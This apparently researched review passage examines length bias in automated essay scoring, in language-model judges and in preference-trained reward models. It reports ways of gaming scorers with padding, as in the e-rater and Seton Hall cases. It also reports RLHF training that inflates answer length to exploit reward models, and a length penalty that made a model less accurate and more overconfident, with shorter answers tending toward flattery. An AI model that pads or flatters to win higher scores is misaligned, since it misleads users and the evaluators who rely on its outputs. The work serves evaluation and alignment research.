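The division is necessary because human marks also contain random errors. If their reliability is 0.745, the level of agreement between two raters, the expected correlation is 0.73 × 0.53 / 0.745, or 0.52. If the official marks average two raters, their reliability is about 0.85 and the expected correlation is 0.45. The actual median was 0.42. Extra errors of this kind could therefore account for two-thirds to nine-tenths of the gap between people and models, leaving fairly little that the models could have missed or corrected.

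The calculation is approximate, because it combines medians across 18 models and treats rank correlations as ordinary ones. The models' errors are also partly systematic. Median QWK was slightly higher between pairs of models (0.529) than between models and human raters (0.481), so the models probably share some scoring tendencies that human raters don't have, though these may have little to do with length.

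Extra errors cannot explain the ELLIPSE result, because they would pull the model's correlation with length below the human 0.18, and it was 0.33. On DREsS, Llama's QWK with human marks was only about 0.4, so errors should have put its correlation with length well below the human one, but it was slightly higher. On these two datasets, the model seems to have given extra credit for length or for something correlated with it.

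A simple next step would be to correlate the proprietary models' scores with essay length, since Rangel and Davalos report those correlations only for the open-weight models. If Claude Fable 5.1 agrees with people at about 0.75 because it judges the same qualities with fewer errors, its scores should correlate with length at roughly 0.64 to 0.73. A much lower figure would suggest that it reaches similar marks while giving less credit for length, though 50 essays would be too few for a precise answer.

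Even with a precise figure, judging whether it is right to give less credit for length would require evidence from outside the marks. Researchers could compare the raters' and models' scores with grades for the same students' untimed coursework, ideally written to a fixed length so that those grades do not also reward length. If adding word count to the models' scores also improved predictions of the coursework grades, length would reflect some skill not captured by the models' scores. If it improved only the match with the original raters, bias would be the more likely explanation.

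To separate the possibilities more directly, researchers could add 150 words of repetition to one copy of an essay and 150 words of relevant new argument to another, then have people and models score both copies and the original. A good scorer would raise its mark only for the new argument. Human essay raters might well fail part of this test, since people gave higher ratings to padded peer reviews in the trial by Goldberg and colleagues. A model that gave both longer versions the same mark as the original would fail a different part, by missing the new argument.

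Rangel and Davalos also identified the essays most worth rereading. On 36 of the 1,000 essays, at least two-thirds of the models differed from the human mark by two marks or more. The models marked 24 of these lower than the human did, and those essays had a median length of 674 words, about twice the typical length. The 12 they marked higher had a median of 236. Careful readers could mark these essays again, trait by trait and without time pressure, as the annotators for Li and Ng did. If they upheld the high human marks for the long essays, the models' marks would be the ones in error.

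Rangel and Davalos think models that give length less weight may be closer to what the marking guide describes. They advise against using length as a scoring feature in decisions that matter to students, but recommend that researchers always report a calibrated length-only baseline. In their results, word count alone, calibrated on 400 human-marked essays, reached a QWK of 0.706. This meets the usual 0.70 requirement for operational scoring, so meeting that requirement doesn't show that a model measures more than length.

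## Language-model judges and preferences between generated texts

When developers compare chatbots or summarisers, they often ask a language model to choose between two texts instead of marking each one separately, as the essay studies did. In this pairwise judging, the judge is given the instruction and two answers, labelled A and B, and picks one or, if the prompt allows, a tie. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so careful developers ask twice and swap the order.

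Researchers reported in 2023 that language-model judges strongly preferred longer answers. Developers have since replaced most of the models involved, and findings from 2026 range from a strong preference for length to almost none, depending largely on how researchers measure it.

### Measuring length bias

Suppose people and a judge compare the same 100 pairs of answers, without ties:

| | Judge picks the longer | Judge picks the shorter |
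|---|---|---|
| People preferred the longer (60 pairs) | 54 | 6 |
| People preferred the shorter (40 pairs) | 16 | 24 |

The simplest measure is how often the judge picks the longer text, which here is 70% of the time. Longer answers may be better, so this rate alone doesn't show bias. People picked the longer text 60% of the time, so the judge exceeds them by 10 percentage points. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, makes the same comparison and reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than people did and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them by 1.9 points less. People also had strong preferences, choosing the longer response 85.6% of the time when they judged relevance in Hindi.

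Random errors can hide a bias from this measure. Suppose people prefer the longer text in 60 of the 100 pairs, and a judge agrees with them 80% of the time, whether they chose the longer text or the shorter one. The judge would pick the longer text in only 56 pairs and seem to prefer short ones. This may be why the average bias in *PRIMEAPE* rose from 4.7 to 6.5 points when the researchers left out three judges of low validity.

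*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that random errors affect less, the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. In the table, these accuracies are 90% and 60%, a gap of 30 points, while the judge with only random errors has a gap of zero. GPT-4o had a gap of 32.9 points when judging answers to questions about images.

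However, this measure treats the human choices as correct. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs, and people choose wrongly 10% of the time. They will prefer the longer answer in 66 pairs and the shorter in 34. A perfect judge would agree with 63 of the 66 choices (95%) but only 27 of the 34 (79%), so it would have a gap of 16 points despite being unbiased. Zou and colleagues corrected labelling errors by hand, which should have reduced this problem.

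When people rate two texts as equal but a judge still picks a winner, a judge with no preference for length should choose the longer text about half the time. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose the longer response in 68.7% of these cases, with rates from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

Researchers can also construct the pairs. A padding test adds words without adding content, so the judge should not prefer the longer version. A truncation test cuts a complete answer short, so the judge should prefer the longer version. A judge that always prefers short texts would do well on the padding test but fail the truncation test. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs short correct answers with longer wrong ones, and long correct answers with shorter wrong ones, so the correct answer should always win.

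When judges give scores instead of choosing, researchers can subtract the human score from the judge's score and regress the difference on length:

judge's score − human score = a + b × length

A positive b means that the judge rewards length more than people do. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrated this on simulated ratings by deliberately adding a reward for length to the judges' scores. The regression revealed the bias, but the usual checks of reliability and agreement with people did not.

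Model judges' scores can agree closely with human scores while the gap between them still varies with length. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a paper on questions about computer code, the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.98 for answers of up to 300 words. The difference between them correlated with length at 0.18, so length accounted for about 3% of its variance. The judges scored answers under 100 words 4.85 points lower than people did, and answers of 100 to 300 words 1.16 points lower.

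The regression can miss a bias if the judge uses a narrower range of scores than people do. Such a judge tends to score short texts higher than people do and long ones lower, as the language models did with American school essays, and this lowers b. The regression also measures only how much more the judge rewards length than people do, so b is zero if both overvalue padding equally.

### Three findings that seem to clash

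In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four LLM judges compared pairs of summaries in both orders. The longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs. Winning summaries were on average 13 to 14 words longer than losing ones, and the correlation between the length difference and the verdict was about 0.25.

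Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, used almost the same correlation but found it below 0.011 for all 21 judges they tested. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that human experts have also compared. They concluded that people validating judges no longer need to prioritize verbosity bias under standard pairwise prompts, but cautioned that they had tested only one prompt and one definition of the bias, with the models' reasoning switched off or limited.

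Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested whether language-model judges prefer padded answers, using 50 pairs that each matched a short answer with an expanded version that was supposed to add no new facts. The shorter answers averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter. Three judges favoured longer answers, one had almost no overall preference and one leaned towards shorter ones.

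All five of Soumik's judges were also among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested:

| Judge | Correlation with length on MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for longer answers in padding test (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

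Soumik also compared 25 answers, averaging 485 words, with versions truncated to about 182 words. Each of the five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of pairs, so the judges that did not reward padding were not simply choosing the shorter text.

The two negative scores are weak evidence that some judges penalise filler. Claude Sonnet 4's −0.12 means that it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one, which could easily be chance. The scores of +0.44 and +0.40 are too large to be chance. In the trial by Goldberg and colleagues, padded peer reviews were rated above the originals 64% of the time, which would be +0.28 on this scale. The texts were different and each person rated only one version, but people seem to be about as susceptible to padding as some of these judges.

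### Model generation and task

Norman and colleagues suggested that sensitivity to verbosity has fallen over the past two generations of models. This probably doesn't explain the conflicting results, because the table shows the same models behaving differently in different studies. Providers can change a hosted model without renaming it, but Llama 3.3 70B has published weights, and it still had the highest score in the padding test and almost no correlation on MT-Bench. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b judged in both the MT-Bench and summarisation studies, and their results differed just as much. Within the MT-Bench study, GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, had the same correlation to three decimal places.

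The task probably matters more. In the summarisation study, the two texts covered the same article and said much the same things. Suppose a judge's preference follows a logistic curve and length adds 0.5 to the longer text's score on the underlying scale. If the texts are otherwise equally good, this raises the longer one's chance of winning from 50% to 62%. If the longer text already leads by 3 points, its chance rises only from 95% to 97%. The same bias will therefore be much more visible among near-equal summaries than among chatbot answers of very different quality. GPT-4o's results also varied widely by task, from near neutrality in Soumik's padding test to a large accuracy gap on questions about images.

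Zarei and colleagues then made the summaries nearly equal in length. A program counted the words in each draft and prompted the model to revise it until the draft's length was within 10% of a target, which was a tenth of the article's length. The longer summary now won about 57% of decided pairs, winners were on average only about one word longer than losers, and the correlation fell to 0.16. Some of the remaining advantage may come from length, because summaries of a 1,000-word article could have from 90 to 110 words.

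The fall from 74% to 57% does not show how much of the original preference was unjustified. The revisions changed content as well as length, and in a short summary 13 words can hold another finding from the article. Without human judgements for comparison, we cannot tell whether the judges had favoured extra facts or just extra words.

When the summaries were equal in length, the judges also had less basis for choosing between them. Forced to choose, they picked the same position even after the summaries were swapped, and so reversed their verdict, on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. They usually favoured the summary next to the article. Zarei and colleagues interpret this as the judges falling back on position when they can't find a clear difference in quality. When judges assessed the summaries criterion by criterion, letting them declare a tie and having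 them write an analysis first reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

### Prompt and definition

Changing the prompt reversed some preferences in Soumik's padding test. Claude Sonnet 4 went from −0.12 with a plain prompt to +0.06 when asked to reason step by step, and GPT-4o went from −0.04 to +0.26. A prompt that combined reasoning with separate scores for five criteria moved them to +0.14 and +0.28. The criteria included completeness and depth of reasoning, which may have encouraged the judges to credit extra text.

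The fuller prompt also raised Claude's agreement with human choices on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%, so a change that makes a judge agree with people more often can also make it favour longer answers. Ties may explain part of the shift towards longer answers. Claude declared a tie in 24% of MT-Bench comparisons with the plain prompt and 12% with the fuller one. If it also declared fewer ties in the padding test, that would have revealed a preference that ties had hidden.

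Soumik's results differ from those of Norman and colleagues partly because the studies define length bias differently. A padding test tries to hold content constant, while a correlation across ordinary answers mixes any bias with real differences in quality. But this makes the near-zero correlations harder to explain. The judges agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of the MT-Bench comparisons in which the experts had a preference. If the better answers were even slightly longer on average, accurate judges' choices would correlate positively with length even without bias. Computing the same correlation for the experts' choices would show whether length and quality are unrelated on MT-Bench.

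The correlations are also smaller than one would expect by chance. If length had no effect, a sample of 2,391 pairs would still typically give a correlation of about 0.016, positive or negative. The largest of the 21 reported values is 0.010, and they average 0.003. The 21 results are not independent, because the judges all saw the same pairs, but the pattern is still surprising.

One possible explanation is how Norman and colleagues combined the two orders, which they do not specify. Suppose answer X is 100 words longer than answer Y, and the judge prefers X in both orders. The first answer is then 100 words longer and wins when X comes first, but is 100 words shorter and loses when Y comes first. If the program recorded the length difference as +100 in both orders, the win and the loss would cancel out, and even a judge that always chose the longer text would have a correlation of zero.

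In that case, only the roughly 10% of pairs where the judge preferred a different text after the swap would contribute, and chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.005. The reported values are close to that, which is a reason to keep checking for length bias despite this result, though it doesn't prove that the program made such a mistake. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, which would let others recompute the correlations.

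### Length or information

Judges may respond less to length itself than to how much information a text seems to offer. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides the reasons a judge prefers a text into two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities independent of length, such as correctness and consistency, while "information mass" is the amount of information, which tends to grow with length. In the experiments, length affected the judges' preferences through information mass.

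Information can be a good reason to prefer an answer, but only if it is true. Zou and colleagues tested this with pairs of answers to questions about images. When one question asked for the name of a park, one answer correctly said that the name was not visible, while the other gave a name and said it was written on a bench. GPT-4o chose the better answer in 85.3% of pairs when that answer was the more informative one, but in only 26.3% when it was the less informative one. It seemed to rely little on the images, since removing them lowered its overall accuracy by only one point.

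The gap between those two accuracies was 59 points, compared with 32.9 points for length, and it was still 44.6 points among pairs of nearly equal length. GPT-4o itself determined which answers were more informative, so the exact figures depend partly on its judgement. Still, they suggest that much of the problem would remain even if answers were equally long.

Giving the judge a reference text to check the answers against helped more. In Zou and colleagues' method, the judge first corrects both answers using the image, merges them into one reference text and then compares the originals with it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%, and its length gap fell from 32.9 to 20.3 points. A simpler version, in which the judge wrote its own reference answer without using the candidates, reduced the length gap further, to 16.9 points, but accuracy fell to 65.1%, slightly below the original 66.5%.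 The judge rejected correct details that its own answer did not mention.

### Longer within a question, no better across writers

An exam-grading study shows that length can closely predict marks even when a wordier writer gains almost nothing. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, August 2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered every question at low, medium and high reasoning effort, producing six sets of answers. The same six configurations then marked all the answers three times, using whatever official answers and scoring criteria the exam boards had published. They did not compare answers in pairs.

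Lin added a blank answer sheet and one with the official answers to check that the marking made sense. The blank sheet got zero every time, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher. The median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge, which could easily be taken for length bias. The comparison between writers looks quite different:

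| Comparison | Average answer length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the same question | Varies | Rank correlation of 0.60–0.74 between length and score |
| Luna, all three efforts | About 230 characters | 0.868 of full marks |
| Sonnet, all three efforts | About 520 characters | 0.875 of full marks |
| Luna, high effort | 234 characters | 0.934 of full marks |
| Sonnet, high effort | 538 characters | 0.879 of full marks |

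Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's but received almost the same scores. Luna's scores ranged from 0.790, the lowest of the six sets, to 0.934, the highest, with almost no change in length.

Lin's explanation is that a fuller answer to a given question is both longer and better, whereas a wordy style adds length without adding points. An invented example shows how both can be true. Two writers answer a question worth four marks, one mark for each point covered:

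| Writer | Answer covering two points | Answer covering four points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 20 words, 2 marks | 40 words, 4 marks | 30 words, 3 marks |
| Wordy | 46 words, 2 marks | 92 words, 4 marks | 69 words, 3 marks |

Length and marks correlate at 0.63 across the four answers, even though the marker gave no credit for length and the wordy writer used 2.3 times as many words for the same average mark.

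Part of the correlations in Lin's study may also have a simpler cause, which is that blank answers are short and get no marks. Lin left the blank and official sheets out of the statistics on agreement between judges, but does not say whether the length correlations leave them out too. If one of eight sheets is blank and gets no marks, and the other seven all get the same mark, the rank correlation between length and score is already 0.58. The comparison between writers does not have this problem.

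That comparison is also limited because it rests on two models' writing styles. If Sonnet's answers were less accurate than Luna's, a bonus for length could have offset the difference and made their averages similar. Human scores would have helped rule this out, but Lin had none. The essay scores are little help either way, because the six sets of answers were within 0.04 of one another.

Lin credits the scoring guidance with preventing length bias, which is plausible but untested. On 12 of the questions, the judges' reliability barely changed when the detailed criteria were removed but the official answers were kept where they existed (0.888, compared with 0.880). Removing the official answers too lowered reliability to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. To show that the guidance also stops judges from rewarding length, Lin would need to repeat the comparison between the concise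 and wordy writers without the guidance.

### Length-controlled win rates

Many chatbot questions have no official answer, so developers have tried to correct for length statistically. The best-known attempt is the AlpacaEval correction by Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), which estimates win rates at equal length. In simplified form, it fits this equation to the judge's choices:

P(model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ

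Here θ is the model's strength relative to the reference model, and ψ adjusts for the instruction, since a model may do better on some tasks than others. The length difference between the two answers is d, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh keeps the length term between −1 and 1, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choices for that model.

Suppose θ is −0.2, φ is 1.2, ψ is 0 and s is 150, and the model's answer is 150 words longer than the reference answer. The length term is 1.2 × tanh(1), or about 0.91, so z is 0.71 and the model's predicted chance of winning is 67%. Setting d to zero, as if the two answers were equally long, leaves z at −0.2 and lowers the predicted chance to 45%. The length-controlled win rate is the average of these equal-length predictions over all the instructions.

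Because of the tanh, each extra word adds less to z than the one before. The first 150 extra words add 0.91, and the next 300 add only 0.28. This makes sense if a judge's preference depends on whether an answer is much longer, but depends little on exactly how much longer.

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote on answers from two anonymous models, later adopted a similar correction. LMSYS (2024), the group behind it, added terms for length and other features of style to the regression that ranks the models. The length term is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

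The correction by Dubois and colleagues adjusts a model judge's choices, while Chatbot Arena's own correction adjusts human votes. Part of the evidence for the first correction was that it brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's unadjusted votes. If people's preference for longer answers is also a bias, agreement with those votes is weaker evidence for the correction. If the preference is reasonable, the leaderboard's correction removes something that users want.

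Correcting for length can go too far, most clearly when the task requires a long answer. If a user asks for ten birthday party ideas and one model lists ten while another stops at four, the longer answer is better because it does what the user asked. A correction that sets the length difference to zero can take away credit for the six extra ideas. It may also leave some bias in place, since GPT-4o still tended to prefer informative but wrong answers when the two answers were about equally long.

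Developers can avoid the statistical correction by asking every model for the same length, as Zarei and colleagues did. They then need to check the length of each output, because models often miss the target. GPT-OSS-120b's first drafts were within 10% of the requested length for 60% of the articles, compared with only 7% for GLM-4.5-Air. Fixed lengths suit summaries, where readers often want a particular length, but are less suitable for open questions, where part of a model's skill is deciding how much to say.

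## What happens when length is rewarded

A measure that works well can stop working once people gain from a high score. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Word counts are especially vulnerable because it is easier to add padding than content.

Suppose three students have 30 minutes to write an essay. They can write 5, 10 and 15 words of useful content a minute, but each can write 30 words of padding a minute. At first nobody pads. Then they learn that longer essays get higher marks, and each spends half the time on padding.

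| Writer | Words before | Words after | Useful words after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 150 | 525 | 75 |
| Average | 300 | 600 | 150 |
| Fluent | 450 | 675 | 225 |

The word count still ranks the writers correctly, but every essay now has half as much content. If only the slow writer pads, the ranking fails too, because the slow writer's 525-word essay outranks the fluent writer's 450-word essay with a sixth of the content. Measuring the correlation between length and quality before the students knew about the reward would not reveal either problem, so testers have to let people try to exploit the measure.

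### Essays written to fool e-rater

For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), ETS had specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software write GRE essays meant to get higher or lower scores from an early version of e-rater than they deserved. According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement against automated scoring from the National Council of Teachers of English, human raters agreed with each other to within one point on 92% of the essays, but e-rater agreed with them that closely on only 65%.

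*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) summarizes a study by the same researchers in which about 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote essays in the normal way. Agreement was 99% between people and 93% between people and e-rater. With the trick essays, agreement was 7 percentage points lower between people and 28 points lower between people and e-rater. The program's high agreement with people depended heavily on writers not trying to exploit it.

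E-rater's scores were more often too high than too low. Some essays got the top score from e-rater but very low scores from people. Some of these repeated whole paragraphs, and others reused key phrases from the question and simply agreed with it, although the task was to analyse it. Exam candidates may be less inventive than these experts, but anyone who knows the trick can repeat a paragraph.

### The placement test at Seton Hall

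Seton Hall University in New Jersey used WritePlacer Plus, a test scored by the program IntelliMetric, to help place new students in writing courses. Scores ran from 2 to 12, and students needed an 8 for the standard course. Staff suspected that the program overvalued length, but its maker kept the scoring method secret. Jones investigated in *ACCUPLACER's Essay-Scoring Technology* by analysing real essays and then submitting altered versions.

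Length explained 85% of the variance in the scores of 221 essays, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.92. That alone could mean that students who wrote more had more to say. The altered essays are better evidence of what the program rewarded:

| Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Padded one essay from 176 to 276 words | 6 | 8 |
| Joined two essays with opposite positions | 7 and 7 | 10 |
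| Joined two essays on different topics | 7 and 7 | 9 |
| Put one essay's sentences in random order | 8 | 8 |
| Corrected 46 errors, mostly in wording and style | 9 | 9 |
| Corrected the spelling and grammar of an error-filled essay | 6 | 8 |

The padding raised a student's score from failing to passing without adding any ideas. The combined essay, which covered two different topics, even got a 9 for focus. Each change was tried on only one essay or pair of essays, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the program clearly rewarded added text that made the essays worse. It also rewarded correct spelling and grammar, so it did more than count words.

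On unaltered essays, however, the program's scores were within one point of the average of three human readers in 136 of 138 cases. The readers had prepared by studying essays grouped by the program's scores, which probably increased the agreement, but the contrast with the altered essays is still large.

The program's preference for longer essays may have come from people. When Jones questioned a 9 for a 486-word essay that was very hard to follow, the test company's chief reader agreed with the score. Jones also noted that every essay longer than 373 words had received at least an 8, so the obvious advice for students was to write at least 400 words. If students followed it, readers could infer less about a writer from a 400-word essay than before.

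### Shell language and the testers' defences

Students can also pad essays with memorised stock phrases, or "shell language", such as "This argument rests on several assumptions, each of which deserves careful examination." Bejar and colleagues tested a program for detecting shell language on more than 200,000 GRE essays and compared its results with the judgement of two scoring experts. They then had a selection of the essays rescored to see whether shell language had affected the original scores.

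Bejar and colleagues found no evidence that shell language had raised the essays' scores. The essays scored lower the second time, but the researchers attributed this to lenient original scoring. Raters may have recognised the stock phrases and ignored them, or the phrases may have made up too little of each essay to matter. Both sets of raters may also have overlooked some shell language, since a memorised sentence looks original to someone reading it for the first time. Even so, the result offers a useful contrast to Seton Hall, because it suggests that adding words does not always raise a score.

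ETS has also changed e-rater. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), a summary of the earlier study, reports that later versions flag repetitive essays and send them straight to human raters. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018) describes a flag for essays written by Babel, a program that generates nonsense. The flag caught such essays without harming a large set of genuine ones, but the paper warns that Babel essays are only one way to trick a scorer.

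A broader safeguard is to keep a human rater involved. On the GRE, according to Wendler and Bridgeman, e-rater only checked the human score, and if the two scores differed after rounding, another person read the essay. A student would therefore gain little by fooling only the program. Padding that also impressed the human rater would go undetected, because the two scores would agree. The problem has outlasted the early programs. Walsh and Ivan (2026) note in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* that studies have frequently found automated scorers vulnerable to features unrelated to what a test is meant to measure.

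### How preference training lengthens answers

Training can create the same incentive for language models, without anyone intending to reward length. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first collect preference data by asking people, or a model judge, to choose the better of two answers. They then train a reward model to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is:

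P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In the last step, optimisation, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the chatbot can move from its original behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, training would ideally multiply each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

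Training can turn a small preference for length into a much larger one. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is 100 words longer and judges choose it 60% of the time. The reward model learns to score it higher by ln(60/40), or 0.405. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before training, and β is 0.2, the odds of the longer answer after training are e^(0.405/0.2), or about 7.6 to 1, so the chatbot gives it 88% of the time.

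Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler method that trains the chatbot on the chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. A preference for length in the data can still affect the chatbot's answers.

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tested how much of RLHF's apparent benefit could come from length by replacing the reward model with a reward for length alone. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), this reproduced most of the measured improvement over a model trained only to imitate example answers. The longer answers may have been somewhat more useful, but padding earned the same reward as information. If the evaluation also favoured length, as model judges of the time often did, much of the measured improvement may not have reflected better answers.

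Answers can still grow much longer in training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a common training method doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on Arena-Hard, a chatbot test. A method that rescales the reward kept the average at 1,178 tokens while the model's score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The researchers describe this gain as at least comparable to that from the usual method. So most of the extra length seems to have been unnecessary for a high score.

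### Taking length out of the reward

*CoLD* (2025) lists several ways to correct a reward model for length bias. The simplest subtracts a fixed amount for each word or token. Another trains one part of the model to capture length bias and a separate part to judge content. A third subtracts the average reward for answers of similar length. If a 300-word answer scores 5 and answers of about that length average 4, its corrected reward is 1. A 100-word answer that scores 4 against an average of 2.5 gets 1.5, so it now ranks higher. Like other length controls, this method under-rewards long answers if they are better on average.

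Some corrections have had little effect on the link between reward and length. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.533. The best method tested lowered this to 0.468, so length still accounted for 22% of the variance in reward, down from 28%. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the rank correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441 after correction in one reward model and did not change significantly in three others. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect real quality, so these figures alone do not measure how much bias is left.

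A correlation near zero can also be misleading. Huang and colleagues refined the comparison with answers of similar length. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, their version raised the average score of 33 reward models on a standard benchmark by 3.11 points. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested it on five reward models in *Reward Bias Substitution*. With all AlpacaEval answers pooled, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

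But training rewards some answers to a question over others, so the correlation within each question matters more than the overall correlation, which hid biases in both directions. Within questions, four of the five corrected models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before the correction. On mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers.

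### The case against penalising length

The main objection of Lamparth and colleagues is that a length penalty can replace one bias with another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, with this reward:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They compared λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one:

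| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The length penalty shortened answers by a sixth, but the model got more facts wrong and expressed more confidence. Training without the penalty had not changed factual accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the penalty worked.

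A likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words. "It was probably 1912, but I'm not certain" is longer than "It was 1912", so a length penalty favours the second answer. Shorter answers may also be more flattering. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, controlling for the model and the post. In the training experiment, however, the length penalty did not significantly change how readily the model gave in to users.

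Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, in some cases only when they retested the method. None of the 30 reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. Lamparth and colleagues proved mathematically that no test on a fixed set of answers can show this, because the outcome also depends on which model developers then train. They recommend training or selecting answers with the corrected reward, using at least two different starting models, and reporting changes in accuracy, length, confidence and flattery.

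The loss of accuracy comes from one small model and one reward model, so it does not show that every length penalty reduces accuracy. The Qwen3-8B result suggests that training can avoid extra length without lowering a chatbot's Arena-Hard score. But Arena-Hard does not directly measure whether a model's confidence is justified, so a high score would not rule out the problem that Lamparth and colleagues found.

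### Training models to explain answers

In May 2026, Bao, Denny and colleagues argued in *RLearner-LLM* that both people and model judges reward long, fluent explanations over logically sound ones, and that DPO, a form of preference training, then teaches models to write that way. They first trained their models on 13,211 explanations by undergraduates, then had them explain the answers to multiple-choice questions in biology, medicine and law.

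Bao and colleagues changed how the training pairs were chosen. In the simpler of two versions, each candidate explanation gets a score that gives equal weight to two measures:

score = 0.5 × entailment + 0.5 × quality rating

Entailment is a small language model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the explanation logically implies the correct answer. Another model rates quality. DPO then trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring explanation in each pair. The other version penalizes length, but so lightly that an explanation would need 2,500 extra words to lose 0.05 points.

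Entailment improved in 11 of 15 combinations of model and subject. For Llama 2 on one biology course, it rose from 0.06 to 0.32. However, the same entailment model had helped choose the training pairs, so some of the improvement may be specific to that model's scoring. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also found that training on entailment alone produced short snippets that repeated the answer, another example of Goodhart's law.

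GPT-4o-mini then judged 100 pairs of explanations in each of three comparisons. In the first, it preferred a wordy Llama 2 model to a more concise one with higher entailment by 69 to 31. In the second, it preferred the newly trained Qwen3-8B to the same model before preference training by 95 to 5. In the third, it preferred its own longer explanations to those of the new Qwen3-8B, also by 95 to 5. Bao and colleagues interpret the first and third results as length bias. The third is weak evidence, because GPT-4o-mini may have favoured its own style, or its explanations may have been better. Self-preference can't explain the first result, but the judge could have preferred the longer explanations for some quality that entailment does not measure.

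None of this shows that preference training itself made explanations longer. Bao and colleagues rely on Park and colleagues (2024) for that claim, and one of their own results suggests the opposite. The concise Llama 2 model in the first comparison was trained with DPO on the quality rating alone, without the entailment measure. Its entailment on the biology course still rose from 0.06 to 0.29, almost nine-tenths of the gain from the combined score. In that case, ordinary preference training made explanations shorter and, by this measure, more logical, so whether it rewards length depends on the preferences used.

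## Whether longer generated explanations are rated better or prove more useful

A high word count can be a sign of fluency in a half-hour essay, but not in an explanation from a language model, because a model can produce extra words very easily. An explanation also needs to be true, relevant and usable for someone who asks why a bank's software rejected a loan application, or what a piece of code does.

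### What "good" can mean for an explanation

Suppose a bank's model rejects an application and generates this explanation: "The applicant's income is too low for a loan of this size." Its quality could mean at least four things:

| Kind of quality | In the loan example | Could length track it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpfulness | Readers give the explanation a high mark | Yes, if they value detail or take length as a sign of care |
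| Correctness | The income really is too low | Probably not, since every added claim can be wrong |
| Faithfulness | The model rejected the application over income and not, say, the postcode | There is no obvious reason why it should |
| Usefulness for a later task | The applicant can work out how much to ask for next time | Up to a point, while readers still lack something they need |

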